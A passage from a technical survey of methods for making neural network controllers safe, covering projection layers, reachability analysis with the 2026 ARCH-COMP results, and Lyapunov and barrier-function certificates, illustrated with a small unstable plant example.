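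Designers could avoid these problems by training an ordinary network and adding the layer afterwards, but the results may be worse. On one benchmark in *Pinet* (2025), training with the layer gave solutions about ten times closer to the optimum than adding it afterwards. In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026), a simulated quadrotor followed its path 41 to 45 percent less accurately when the layer was added only after training.

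With 10,000 training examples, Findeisen and colleagues' drone reached its goal in 102 of 108 flights when they trained its network with the layer, and in 60 when they added the layer after training. With the full set of about 83,000 examples, adding it afterward did better, with 102 successful flights compared with 96. In one failed flight, the layer added after training changed the network's output to zero acceleration. The drone stopped, its sensor readings stayed the same, and the network kept producing the same output.

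### Does the constraint make the network less capable?

A network that always outputs zero meets many safety constraints but is useless, so it matters how much a projection layer limits the functions a network can approximate. Min and Azizan proved that if the permitted set is convex and nonempty for every input, the layer adds no restriction beyond the constraint itself. If a family of ordinary networks can approximate every function in some class as closely as desired, those networks with a projection layer can do the same for every function in that class that satisfies the constraint.

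The proof uses the triangle formed by three points: the permitted action t that the network should output, the forbidden action u that it proposes, and the projected action P(u). Because the permitted set is convex, the angle at P(u) is at least 90 degrees. The side from u to t is therefore the longest, so P(u) is closer to t than u is. For example, if the target is (0.5, 0.5), the proposal (1, 0.6) is 0.51 away and the projected action (0.7, 0.3) is 0.28 away.

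The formula for several constraints can increase the error, since its output of (1, 0) is 0.71 away from the same target. But it multiplies the error by at most 1 + 2‖A⁺‖‖A‖, which is bounded if A varies continuously over a closed and bounded set of inputs. The corrected output can therefore be made as accurate as desired by starting with a sufficiently accurate network.

As with the GroupSort theorem, training may still fail to find the right network. In one experiment, Min and Azizan trained networks on 50 points between −1.2 and 1.2 and tested them between −2 and 2. The mean squared error was 0.16 with the layer and 1.85 without it. When the training data covered the whole range, the error was 0.06 with the layer and 0.04 without it. The constraint improved accuracy where there were no training data because it supplied information about the function there.

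### Permitted actions for the small plant

In the small control problem, the next state 1.5x + u must lie between −2 and 2, and u must lie between −1 and 1. The permitted actions are therefore

max(−1, −2 − 1.5x) ≤ u ≤ min(1, 2 − 1.5x).

At x = 1.8, the permitted actions run from −1 to −0.7, so a projection layer changes a proposal of −0.2 to −0.7. The next state is exactly 2, where the only permitted action is −1. If the network keeps proposing −0.2, the layer keeps outputting −1, and the state remains safe but stays at 2 instead of moving toward zero.

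At x = 2.1, the upper limit is −1.15, which is below the lower limit of −1, so the permitted set is empty and the layer has no valid output. If a designer left the motor's limit out of the constraint, the layer would output −1.15, which the motor could not deliver. The theorems about these layers assume that the permitted set is never empty. Min and Azizan state this assumption, as does *Learning Safe-by-Design Neural Network Controllers* (2026), which describes another layer for constraints that depend on the state.

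A badly chosen constraint, such as the −3 to 3 requirement from the first section, can lead the plant into a state where no action is permitted. At x = 2.5, the layer permits actions from −1 to −0.75, but even −1 leads to x = 2.75, where no action is permitted. To guarantee a permitted action at every step, the constraint must keep the state in a control invariant set, and certifying such a set is a separate task.

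Yun and colleagues avoid computing the whole set in advance. They start with a small certified region around an equilibrium, where a simple linear controller can keep the machine indefinitely. They then train a backup policy to reach this region quickly without breaking the constraint. At each step, the layer simulates the backup policy from the current state and permits only actions after which the backup policy can still return the machine safely to the region. If the machine starts in a state the backup policy can recover from, the backup policy's own action is always permitted, so there is always at least one permitted action. A poor backup policy reduces the range of states in which the machine can operate but does not invalidate the guarantee.

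They tested this on a simulated quadrotor with a ten-dimensional state. It had to follow a vertical loop that reached 3.5 metres while staying below a ceiling at 3 metres. All 10,000 test flights stayed below the ceiling. When they removed the layer after training, no flights stayed below it, presumably because the network had learned to rely on the layer. The guarantee assumes that the quadrotor's dynamics and current state are known exactly.

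### Permitted sets in several pieces

A robot facing an obstacle may be allowed to pass on the left or on the right but not to go straight ahead. Its permitted set is then not convex, so the triangle argument no longer applies. *ShardNet* (Chung and Kousik, 2026) handles permitted sets made up of several polyhedra, which are convex shapes with flat sides.

The network works in four steps:

1. A base network proposes an action.
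2. A second network, the classifier, estimates the distance from the proposal to each polyhedron.
3. A fixed rule turns the estimates into scores. A polyhedron that already contains the proposal scores 0, an empty one scores 1, and every other one scores strictly between 0 and 1.
4. The layer picks the polyhedron with the lowest score and projects the proposal onto it with a quadratic program.

If at least one polyhedron is nonempty, the lowest score is below 1, so the layer never picks an empty one. The output is therefore permitted even if the classifier is badly trained. A bad classifier can only send the proposal to a polyhedron farther away than necessary.

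Designers usually specify a requirement on the next state, but the layer's constraint must be on the action. Chung and Kousik first compute every pair of state and action that leads to a safe next state. They then fix the state at its current value to get the permitted actions. For the small plant, the safe pairs (x, u) form a polygon, and cutting it at x = 1.8 gives the actions from −1 to −0.7. The plant model must be piecewise linear, like a ReLU network, so that the safe pairs form a union of polyhedra.

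Their experiments use the double integrator, a plant whose state is a position and a velocity and whose action is an acceleration. In the first, a network had to copy a given linear policy while staying in a safe set made of two polyhedra. A network trained in the ordinary way copied the policy almost perfectly, with a loss of 0.000008, but broke the constraint at many states. An earlier repair method by the same researchers made that network safe but raised the loss to 0.8. ShardNet was safe throughout training and reached a loss of 0.3. Some loss is unavoidable for a safe network because the given policy was itself unsafe in places.

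The other experiments replace the given safe set with a learned value function Q(x, u), a ReLU network whose output should be zero or less when taking action u in state x is safe. The guarantee depends on two assumptions about Q:

- if Q(x, u) ≤ 0, the state x satisfies the safety requirement;
- if Q(x, u) ≤ 0, the next state has at least one action for which Q is again zero or less.

The second assumption makes the safe set control invariant. Training does not ensure either assumption, so Chung and Kousik check Q and retrain it on counterexamples. An existing method treated every sample it could not prove safe as a counterexample, so the safe set shrank more than necessary. Chung and Kousik first run an exact check with a mixed-integer solver and retrain only on real violations. Their certified set was more than three times larger than the existing method's, and they needed 113 rounds of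 retraining instead of 444.

They then ran 3,000 trajectories of ten steps on each value function. Every trajectory was safe on the two verified functions. On the unverified one, 0.667 percent broke the safety requirement and 0.167 percent reached a state with no permitted action. Projection makes errors in Q more dangerous because it places corrected actions on the boundary of the permitted set, where Q is most likely to be wrong.

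The method may be hard to scale. The value functions had one hidden layer of 64 neurons and the plant had only two state variables, yet the permitted sets consisted of 5,325 to 13,251 polyhedra. The checks on Q also become much slower as the number of dimensions grows.

### Networks that are affine over a region

*POLICE* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2022) instead forces a ReLU network to be affine (a linear function plus a constant) over a chosen convex region. The method passes the region's corners through the network and, layer by layer, shifts each neuron's bias just enough that the neuron's input has the same sign at every corner. The input then has that sign throughout the region, so no neuron switches on or off there and the network stays affine. This made training 1.4 to 6.6 times slower in the paper's tests but adds nothing to the running time afterwards. *mPOLICE* (Ataei, Cheong and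 Butscher, 2025) extends the method to several regions.

An affine controller is not necessarily safe. For example, the method can force the two-neuron policy, u = 1 − ReLU(1.5x + 1) + ReLU(1.5x − 1), to be affine for x between −1 and 1. The first neuron's input runs from −0.5 to 2.5, so the method adds 0.5 to its bias. The second neuron's input runs from −2.5 at one corner of the region to 0.5 at the other. Because one corner falls on each side of zero, the method applies its rule for ties and turns the neuron on by adding 2.5 to its bias. Both neurons now compute 1.5x + 1.5 and cancel out, so the policy outputs 1 everywhere in the region, and from x = 1 the next state is 2.5.

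The designer has to add a safety condition and train the network to meet it. The affine form makes this condition easy to check, because an affine function takes its largest and smallest values at the corners of the region. For the small plant, if 1.5x + u lies between −2 and 2 at both x = −1 and x = 1, it does so at every state in between. The number of corners can be a problem, however, because a box with d inputs has 2^d of them, compared with d + 1 for a triangle-like region.

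### Corrections that stop at a tolerance

Constraints with curved boundaries generally have no simple projection formula, so many methods correct the output in small steps. Each step reduces the violation, and the method stops when the remaining violation is small. DC3 (Donti, Rolnick and Kolter, 2021) works this way. Min and Azizan compared it with their layer on a simulated vehicle that had to avoid two obstacles. The constraints required more than avoiding a collision. A lower cost means better driving.

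| Method | Cost | Largest accumulated violation |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained network | 422 | 157.6 |
| Penalty for violations in training | 480 | 6.9 |
| DC3 | 480 | 6.9 |
| HardNet | 519 | 0 |
| Conventional controller with a safety filter | 948 | 0 |

DC3 did no better than a simple penalty here. HardNet met the constraints exactly, at a cost about 8 percent higher.

On an unstable plant, even a tiny violation can matter. If the small plant is at x = 2 and the layer outputs −0.999 instead of −1, the next state is 2.001. Even with the strongest correction, the distance beyond 2 then grows by half at every step, and the state passes 3 after 18 more steps. Aiming for −1.9 to 1.9, as with tanh, prevents this because the tolerance is smaller than the margin.

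A stepwise method can stay inside the permitted set throughout. Findeisen and colleagues' method starts at the centre of an ellipsoid of permitted actions and moves toward the network's proposal. They prove that with suitable step sizes, every step ends inside the ellipsoid, so stopping early makes the result less accurate but never forbidden. In their drone tests, the average distance from the exact projection was about 1.4 metres per second squared after one step and about 0.1 after ten.

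### Who supplies the permitted set?

All of these projection layers need the permitted set for the current input. The designer can compute this set from the plant model when the input is the state, as in the small problem, but for an image input, nobody can write down which steering angles are permitted for which pixel values. Only a fixed output range, the weakest guarantee, avoids this problem, because it is the same for every input.

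The layer can, however, use different inputs from the network. In the drone system, the policy network receives 32 laser range readings, the drone's velocity and directions to the next waypoint. The layer receives a map and the drone's measured position and velocity. A planner covers the free space along the route with overlapping cells, and the layer permits only accelerations that keep the drone in its current cell.

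In simulation, the layer prevented collisions even with an untrained network, which hit a wall on every flight without it. None of the flights with the layer reached the goal, however. In a later test on 72 new mazes, a network trained on 10,000 examples hit a wall in 18 of 1,296 flights, and adding the layer without changing the weights prevented every collision. The proof covers flight in still air. When Findeisen and colleagues simulated gusts of wind, the drone sometimes left its cell even though all its accelerations were permitted.

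The reply therefore answers the objection for machines that have a reliable map and measure their own state. The controller is also less end to end, because engineers have to build the map, the state measurement and the planner separately. Safety then depends on those parts being correct rather than on the network's weights.

Suppose the small plant's true state is 1.8 and the estimate is 1.7. The layer permits actions up to 2 − 1.5 × 1.7 = −0.55. If it outputs −0.55, the next state is 2.15, from which no permitted action can recover. If the designer knows that the error is at most 0.1, the layer can permit only actions that are safe for every state within 0.1 of the estimate. This lowers the limit to −0.7 and keeps the plant safe. If the estimate comes from a camera, the designer needs a proved bound on the error of the network that reads the image.

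## Can reachability analysis show where the controlled system will go?

Reachability analysis uses a trained network and a plant model to compute a set that contains every state the closed loop can reach from given starting states. This can prove that the machine stays safe for a finite time. Unlike a projection layer, which changes the network's output to meet a constraint, reachability analysis leaves the network as it is.

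### The algorithm

At step k, the closed loop can be in any state in its reachable set R(k). If F is the function that combines the policy and the plant, then R(k+1) is the set of all F(x) with x in R(k). An exact calculation is usually impractical, so a tool computes larger sets S(k) in a loop:

1. Start with a set S(0) that contains all the starting states.
2. Bound the actions the network can take in the current set.
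3. Push the states and actions through the plant model and add any disturbance.
4. Enclose the result in a set with a simple shape, which becomes the new current set.
5. Compare this set with the requirement, then return to step 2.

*Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) proves by induction that the method is sound. S(0) contains R(0). If S(k) contains R(k), then F(S(k)) contains R(k+1), and S(k+1) encloses F(S(k)). So if none of the computed sets touches the unsafe region, no trajectory enters it. If one of them does, the result is "unknown", because the overlap may consist entirely of states that the machine never reaches.

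### How the bounds grow

Suppose the policy for the small plant is u = −clip(x, −1, 1), which is −x clipped to the permitted range. For x between −1 and 1, the action is −x and the next state is 1.5x − x = 0.5x, so the state halves at every step.

Suppose a tool finds that the actions lie between −1 and 1 but does not track which action belongs to which state. It has to allow for x = 1 together with u = 1, although the policy never produces that pair, so it computes a largest next state of 2.5.

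| Step | True largest state | Bound if action and state are independent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 4.75 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 8.125 |

The bound passes the safety limit of 2 after one step. When the current bound w is at least 1, the next bound is 1.5w + 1. The real controller subtracts its action, but the calculation adds it, as if the controller were a disturbance.

Everett, Habibi and colleagues (2021), in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, criticise earlier methods for this reason. Their method bounds the action by linear functions of the state and substitutes these into the plant model before computing the largest next state. In the example, the linear function is u = −x and the result is exact. When they also split the starting set, the method was five times less conservative than an earlier one based on semidefinite programming and needed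 150 times less computation.

Step 4 of the algorithm also adds error, through what is known as the wrapping effect. Suppose a plant rotates a two-dimensional state by 45 degrees at each step, and the tool encloses each result in an upright square. The upright square has to be √2 times as wide as the rotated square it encloses. After eight steps the true set is back where it started, but the computed set is 16 times as wide.

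### Keeping action and state together

Both errors shrink if the tool gives each source of uncertainty its own symbol and carries the symbols through the network and the plant. Trapiello, Combastel and Zolghadri (2023) base their method on this idea in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes*.

For example, let the small plant start anywhere between −2 and 2, and write x = 2e₁ with e₁ between −1 and 1. The clip function bends in this range, but it never differs from the line 2x/3 by more than 1/3. The action is therefore −2x/3 + e₂/3, where e₂ also lies between −1 and 1, and the next state is

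1.5x − 2x/3 + e₂/3 = 5x/6 + e₂/3 = 5e₁/3 + e₂/3.

This lies between −2 and 2, which is the true range. With action and state treated as independent, the bound would be 4.

**Taylor models** use a polynomial in the starting state and time, plus an interval that covers the polynomial's error. They suit plants that follow differential equations, where the tool has to enclose the whole path between two controller updates. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (Shen and Chou, 2026) describes how a tool finds the interval. The tool starts with a candidate interval, integrates the plant's equations with it included, and checks whether the resulting error fits inside it. If so, the candidate is a valid bound for the whole time step; otherwise, the tool tries a larger one.

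**Polynomial zonotopes** extend the zonotopes from the section on output ranges by allowing powers and products of the symbols. For example, the points (e, e²), with e between −1 and 1, form a piece of a parabola. A polynomial zonotope can represent this curve exactly, while an ordinary zonotope must also include points off the curve. Applying a polynomial to a polynomial zonotope gives another polynomial zonotope, so a plant model made only of sums and products adds no error.

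*Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes* (Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues, 2022) applies the same property to the network. It replaces each neuron with a quadratic function and adds an interval to cover the difference. If a ReLU's input s lies between −2 and 2, one of its formulas gives (s + 2)²/8, which is never below the ReLU and at most 0.5 above it. An ordinary zonotope encloses the ReLU in a sloped band of height 1 over the same range. But the description of the set gets longer with every layer, so the tool has to simplify it from time to time, which adds some error back.

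Taylor polynomials are most accurate near a single point, so they work less well when the set is wide. Xie and Alanwar prove that for functions such as the sigmoid, there is a width beyond which Taylor polynomials don't help, whatever their degree. This width is smallest for controllers that switch sharply between two modes, at the states where they switch. Chebyshev polynomials, which fit the whole interval, have no such limit. For 1/(1 + 25x²) between −1 and 1, an enclosure based on a Taylor polynomial of degree 10 was 30 million times the true width, while one based on a Chebyshev polynomial of the same degree was 1.3 times the true width.

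**Input splitting** divides the starting set into pieces and analyses each one separately. It helps even a tool that treats action and state as independent, because a narrower piece allows fewer impossible state-action pairs. If the tool cuts the range from −1 to 1 into pieces of width δ, its bound for the clip policy after one step is 0.5 + δ. The bound is 2.5 with no cuts (δ = 2) and 0.6 with 20 pieces (δ = 0.1).

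The number of pieces grows quickly with the number of state variables. Dividing each variable's range into 20 intervals produces 160,000 pieces for four variables and about 4 × 10^15 for twelve. Tools therefore split only a few variables or use few cuts. In one test by Shen and Chou, using eight pieces reduced the volume of the computed sets by 70 percent. The running time rose only from 2.1 to 4.8 milliseconds because a graphics processor handled the pieces in parallel.

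If the plant model is linear, a tool can compute reachable sets exactly, without over-approximation, as Zhang and Xu (2022) do in *Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Systems Based on Constrained Zonotopes*. But exact methods for ReLU networks split the set wherever a neuron could be either on or off, and in a closed loop they repeat this at every control step. Kochdumper and colleagues point out that early tools had to merge the many resulting sets, which often brought back large over-approximation errors.

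### Verisig and the limits of algorithms

A problem is decidable if there is an algorithm that would always give an answer, given enough time. For a ReLU network, an algorithm can decide any linear property of the output by checking every on-off pattern of its neurons. Sigmoid networks are harder because they contain exponentials.

Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues (2019), in *Verisig*, proved two results about the outputs of sigmoid networks:

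- For one hidden layer, the problem is decidable when each input lies in an interval. The proof needs rational weights, and it needs the exponentials of the biases and of the rescaled input limits to be rational too. Tiny changes to the network's parameters are enough to meet the conditions on them.
- For more layers, the problem is decidable if Schanuel's conjecture is true. This is a statement about algebraic relations between numbers and their exponentials, and it was unproved when they wrote.

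They also showed that the problem becomes decidable for any number of layers if the algorithm may relax every constraint by a small fixed amount. None of these results covers the closed loop over unlimited time. That problem is undecidable in general for nonlinear plants, so every tool must return "unknown" in some cases.

Verisig itself turns the network into a differential equation. The sigmoid σ satisfies σ′ = σ(1 − σ), so the function g(t) = σ(tx) satisfies

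g′ = x g (1 − g), with g(0) = 0.5.

At t = 1, g equals σ(x), so solving this equation over one unit of artificial time gives a neuron's output. Verisig does this layer by layer with the plant paused. The network and the plant then form a single system of differential equations with switches between them, and the existing tool Flow* can enclose its solutions with Taylor models.

Ivanov and colleagues tested Verisig on Mountain Car, a standard reinforcement learning task in which a weak car has to back up one hill to gain enough speed to climb another. The task usually counts as solved if the average reward over 100 runs is at least 90. They tried to prove a reward of at least 90 from every starting position between −0.6 and −0.4, for a network with two hidden layers of 16 neurons. The network acts very differently from different positions, so they split the range into 13 pieces. Verisig proved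 the bound for 12 of them, in 8 to 24 minutes each. It failed on the piece from −0.6 to −0.59, and a simulation from −0.6 then gave a reward of 88, which showed that the network had a real weakness there, probably because few training runs had started in that piece.

The second test was a simulated quadrotor that had to stay within 0.32 metres of a planned path for 30 steps. Its starting positions filled a square 10 centimetres wide, split into 16 pieces. All 16 proofs succeeded but took about seven and a half hours in total. The network chose among eight fixed actions, and Verisig had to follow every sequence of choices that the uncertainty allowed.

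### The 2026 competition

The annual ARCH-COMP competition has a category for closed loops with neural network controllers. In 2026, four tools took part, on 12 benchmarks. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe the networks as fairly simple. None has more than a thousand neurons or five hidden layers. The network with the most inputs (12) and the most outputs to the plant (6) controls a model of an airplane.

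The table gives running times in seconds for some of the proofs. CORA relies on polynomial zonotopes. CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach use Taylor models for the plant and other methods for the network.

| Benchmark | State variables | Time covered | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 5 s | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| Unicycle, a simple car model | 4 | 10 s | 8.0 | 10.5 | 7.1 |
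| Double pendulum, first controller | 4 | 1 s | undecided | 67 | 825 |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 5 s | 33 | 3,466 | undecided |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s | undecided | no result | undecided |
| CartPole | 4 | 10 s | 227, smaller starting set | undecided | no result |

The fourth tool, immrax, has results for only five benchmarks. It modeled the network as reacting continuously instead of at fixed intervals, so its results apply to a slightly different system.

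The quadrotor has to rise to a height of about 1 metre and stay within 6 centimetres of it. Its position and speed can start up to 0.4 from zero in each direction. CORA proved in 33 seconds that the quadrotor meets this requirement from every starting point in that range, while CROWN-Reach had to split the starting set into 1,024 pieces and took almost an hour. JuliaReach succeeded only after its developers shrank the starting range from 0.4 to 0.004 in all six variables, which reduces the volume of the starting set by a factor of a trillion.

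In the docking benchmark, a spacecraft's speed must stay below a limit that falls as the spacecraft approaches its target. Simulations suggest that the controller works, but CORA's computed sets grew too large to be useful. Sasaki and colleagues blame the nonlinear form of the speed limit. The margin is also small at the closest starting point, where the highest starting speed is 0.396 metres per second and the limit is 0.403, so overestimating that speed by 2 percent is enough to make the proof fail. JuliaReach proved the property when its developers halved the range of starting velocities.

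CartPole is difficult for a different reason, which is that the network acts every 0.02 seconds. A proof covering ten seconds must analyze the network 500 times, and each analysis can add error. At the end, the pole's angle must be within 0.001 of upright. CORA proved this for a starting set with 40 percent of the specified width in each of the four variables, or about 2.6 percent of the specified volume.

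The tools also showed that some controllers fail. The airplane leaves its permitted region within seven control steps when every uncertain starting value is at its maximum. The second double-pendulum controller, which the benchmark labels "more robust", violates its requirement from a similar corner of its range of starting values. CORA searches for such failures with ordinary simulations. If it finds one, it recomputes that run with reachable sets, because rounding errors could make the simulation wrong.

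VerticalCAS is a relative of ACAS Xu that tells a pilot to climb or descend. The aircraft must never get within 100 feet vertically of an intruder, whichever allowed response the pilot chooses. The tools tested only two fixed responses. When the pilot always picked the middle acceleration, CORA and CROWN-Reach proved safety for two of the four starting climb rates and found violations for the other two. When the pilot always picked the acceleration that brought the aircraft closer together, they could prove safety for only one of the four. None of these proofs covers a pilot who varies the response from step to step.

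The 2025 competition used the same 12 benchmarks and hardware, and a fifth tool, NNV, also took part (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025, *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*). The four returning tools solved essentially the same problems in both years. JuliaReach became much faster, cutting its time on the double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14, but the added speed didn't let it solve any of the unsolved problems. Verifiers for single decisions made clearer progress over the same year.

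### Training for small reachable sets

The largest improvement in the 2026 results came from changing the controller instead of the tool. In the navigation benchmark, a robot must avoid an obstacle and reach a goal after six seconds. The benchmark comes with two controllers, each with two hidden layers of 64 neurons. One was trained with ordinary reinforcement learning and the other with set-based training, which, like certified training, adjusts the weights using small sets of inputs instead of single points.

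| Tool | Ordinary controller | Set-trained controller |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | 412 s | 2.3 s |
| CROWN-Reach | 135 s, 640 pieces | 22 s, 25 pieces |
| JuliaReach | undecided | 7.6 s |

CORA had to split the starting set repeatedly to verify the ordinary controller. It verified the set-trained controller about 180 times faster, and JuliaReach could verify only the set-trained one. The comparison covers one task and one network of each kind, so the size of the gain may not carry over to other systems.

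Shen and Chou's DiffReach goes further and includes the closed loop in training. At each training step, it computes reachable sets over several control steps and adds a penalty based on the sum of their widths. Every operation is differentiable, so the usual gradient methods can reduce the penalty along with the tracking error. Early in training, the sets can become enormous, which makes the gradients useless, so training begins with a single control step and gradually adds more.

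The controllers trained this way followed their targets almost as well as ordinary ones and had much smaller reachable sets. An engineer still has to compute the sets for the finished controller, because the penalty alone doesn't guarantee anything. When the plant model is a trained network, the guarantee from those sets applies to the model and not directly to the machine.

DiffReach can also handle many state variables. For six simulated quadrotors linked by spring-like forces, with 72 state variables in total, it computed reachable sets over 100 steps in 0.2 seconds. In the position variables, these sets were on average 1.37 times as wide as the range that 100,000 sampled trajectories covered. But for a neural controller on a single quadrotor, making the horizon five times longer raised the typical volume of the computed sets from 1.9 to 18.6 times the sampled volume, excluding the 42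 percent of cases in which the computed volume became infinite. Splitting the starting set into eight pieces lowered the 18.6 to 6.2 and the 42 percent to 24 percent.

A designer can also work backward from the goal. A backward reachable set contains the states from which some permitted action leads into a target set. For the small plant, suppose the target is −1 to 1. The controller can reach it in one step from any state between −4/3 and 4/3, since at the upper end 1.5 × 4/3 − 1 = 1. It can reach it in two steps from any state between −14/9 and 14/9, or about ±1.56.

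Xu, Serry and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets*, computed a chain of backward reachable sets for a simulated car that had to drive around obstacles. They then trained a network to move the car from each set toward the centre of the next. Their theorem shows that a suitable action exists at every state in the chain, even under disturbances, but not that the network will choose it. They decided against a reachability proof for the finished network because the tools handle only a few state variables and short horizons.

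Instead they ran 1,000 random simulations from each of three starting regions, all successful, and used conformal prediction, a statistical method, to conclude that a new run would have at least a 99.9 percent chance of success. This figure is an average over the random choice of both the test runs and the new run. By the rule of three, a particular controller with 1,000 successes could still have a failure rate of about 0.3 percent. Both figures hold only if future starts and disturbances follow the same distribution as those in the tests.

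### Short horizons and small starting sets

The competition's proofs for the full starting sets cover between 1 and 20 seconds. A proof for ten seconds does not rule out a failure in the eleventh, as the small plant showed with the policy u = −0.4x, which let the state grow slowly. A longer horizon also gives the over-approximation more steps to grow.

The starting sets are also narrow. The unicycle begins in a square 5 centimetres wide, with its heading known to within 0.01 radians, or about 0.6 degrees. Covering every position in a 10-by-10-metre yard would take 40,000 such squares, and covering every heading as well would take about 25 million starting sets. JuliaReach takes seven seconds per set, so checking them all would take more than five years on one machine, and would cover only a single narrow range of speeds. Larger starting sets would reduce the number but make each proof harder.

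A small starting set may be enough for a machine that always starts from the same dock or launch pad. An engineer could also compute reachable sets during operation, from the machine's latest measured state. Shen and Chou did this for a robot arm that pushed a T-shaped block across a table. Their planner compared possible action sequences about ten times a second and penalised those with large or unsafe reachable sets. Each calculation covered only a short period ahead, and the penalty did not guarantee that a safe sequence would exist at the next update.

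A finite calculation can prove safety for all time when the reachable set lies inside the starting set. With the clip policy, the set after one step runs from −0.5 to 0.5, which is inside the starting set of −1 to 1, so repeating the step can never lead outside the starting set. This does not work for most of the benchmark problems, because the machine is moving toward a goal and its reachable sets move away from where they began.

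## Can safety or stability be proved for all time?

A certificate is a function of the state that proves a property, such as safety or stability, for all time by satisfying a condition on single steps. A verifier checks this condition for every state in a region. Because it doesn't follow the system forward in time, errors can't build up from step to step as they do in reachability analysis.

### Lyapunov and barrier functions

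A Lyapunov function V is zero at a target state, positive everywhere else, and falls at every step of the closed loop, rather like the energy of a pendulum with friction. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, require it to fall by at least a fixed fraction κ:

V(x(k+1)) ≤ (1 − κ) V(x(k)).

This must hold for every state in a set S, which contains the states that lie inside a chosen box and have V less than a threshold ρ. Every step from S must also end inside the box.

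If x(k) is in S, then V is below ρ and falls, so it is still below ρ at the next step. The next state is also in the box, so it is in S, and by the same argument so is every state after it. After k steps, V is at most (1 − κ)^k times its starting value. This bound shrinks to zero, and V is zero only at the target, so the state tends to the target. A controller's region of attraction is the set of starting states from which the state tends to the target, so S is a certified part of that region.

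A control barrier function h is zero or positive in the safe set and negative outside it. In a common version, every state with h ≥ 0 must have a permitted action that gives

h(x(k+1)) ≥ (1 − γ) h(x(k)), with γ between 0 and 1.

If the controller always chooses such an action, h can shrink but never becomes negative, so the state stays safe forever. A proof about a trained network has to show that the network's actions meet this condition. Safety filters use the same functions to correct actions while the machine runs.

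For the small plant, h = 2 − |x| is a barrier function. The policy u = −0.5x satisfies the barrier condition but does not make x² decrease.

The policy u = −clip(x, −1, 1) does better. When x is within 1 of zero, the next state is 0.5x, so x² falls to a quarter of its value. When x is between 1 and 2, the next state is 1.5x − 1, which is positive and smaller than x, so x² also falls. By symmetry, x² falls for every nonzero x with |x| < 2.

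No other controller can enlarge this region, because the action limit itself fixes the boundary at 2.

A certificate may still cover only part of the region where the policy works. With V = x² and κ = 0.1, the condition holds only up to about |x| = 1.81. The policy also works between there and |x| = 2, but the state moves inward too slowly to meet the condition.

### Training the controller and certificate together

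For most machines, nobody can write down a suitable V by hand. Researchers therefore train a network for V together with the controller, in a loop between a learner and a verifier:

1. Start with a rough controller and V, often from linear control theory.
2. Search for states that violate the condition.
3. Add those states to the training data and adjust both networks.
4. When the search finds no more violations, run a complete verifier. If it finds one, return to step 3.

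On the small plant, suppose the loop starts with V = x² and u = −0.4x. The search finds a violation at x = 1, where the next state is 1.1. Training on that state strengthens the correction. Once the policy reaches u = −0.6x, clipped to the permitted range, V decreases at every nonzero state with |x| < 2.

Earlier methods ran a slow solver every time they searched for violations. Yang and colleagues searched with gradient steps instead and ran the verifier α,β-CROWN only after training. They also changed the condition used to certify a region. Earlier methods required V to fall everywhere in the box, then certified the largest set of the form V < c that fitted inside it. In a two-dimensional example from Yang and colleagues, the controller pulls every state in a square straight toward the centre, and V is the squared distance from the centre. The new condition certifies the whole square, while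 the older one certifies only the circle that fits inside it, which covers 79 percent of the square. The difference grows with dimension, since a ball fills only 8 percent of a box in six dimensions and 1.6 percent in eight.

The new condition allows V to rise outside S, which was essential for a simulated drone that moves in a vertical plane and has six state variables. When V had to fall throughout the box, the gradient search kept finding violations, and training never produced a controller that could pass verification.

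Yang and colleagues also certified controllers that do not receive the full state. A second network, called an observer, estimates the state from the sensor readings. The proof must cover both the true state and the estimation error, which doubles the number of variables. In one test, a drone had to hold its height using six lidar distances, and the proof covered eight variables instead of four. The proof allows for a wrong initial estimate but assumes that the lidar has no noise.

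*Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2024) improved on these results with a form of certified training that covers the whole box. The method divides the box into smaller ones and keeps splitting those where the proof fails. After training, α,β-CROWN starts its verification from these smaller boxes.

The table gives the certified region as a share of the box that Shi and colleagues searched, and the time the final proof took.

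| System | Variables | Yang and colleagues | Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, strong motor | 2 | 42%, 33 s | 88%, 1.8 s |
| Vehicle following a path | 2 | 51%, 39 s | 58%, 3 s |
| Pendulum, only the angle measured | 4 | 27%, 94 s | 52%, 5.3 s |
| Drone, full state measured | 6 | 0.06%, 1.1 h | 1.0%, 49 s |
| Drone with lidar | 8 | 0.0007%, 8.9 h | 0.11%, 0.8 h |

For the lidar drone, the certified volume grew by a factor of 164, which is equivalent to making the region only about 1.9 times as wide in each of its eight variables. The proof still took a lot of computation. α,β-CROWN examined 2.7 billion boxes, and it did not finish within 12 hours when run without the boxes from training.

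The final check matters because mistakes are easy to miss. Yang and colleagues found that an earlier program for a six-variable aircraft had skipped parts of the box, and training no longer succeeded once they corrected the error. Shi and colleagues later certified a controller for the same aircraft.

Newer work also simplifies what the verifier has to check. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) uses network structures that make V positive by construction, and it enlarges the certified region after training without changing the weights. But *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) proves that verifying a Lyapunov function made of flat pieces, such as a ReLU network, is co-NP-complete. This is the counterpart of the result that finding counterexamples for ReLU networks is NP-complete, and it limits verifiers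 in the same way.

### Policies already trained by reinforcement learning

Training the controller and V together makes the proof easier, but many engineers already have a policy from reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning often also produces a value function, which estimates the total future cost from each state. The value function is a natural candidate for V, but it may not fall at every step because the discount factor gives later costs less weight.

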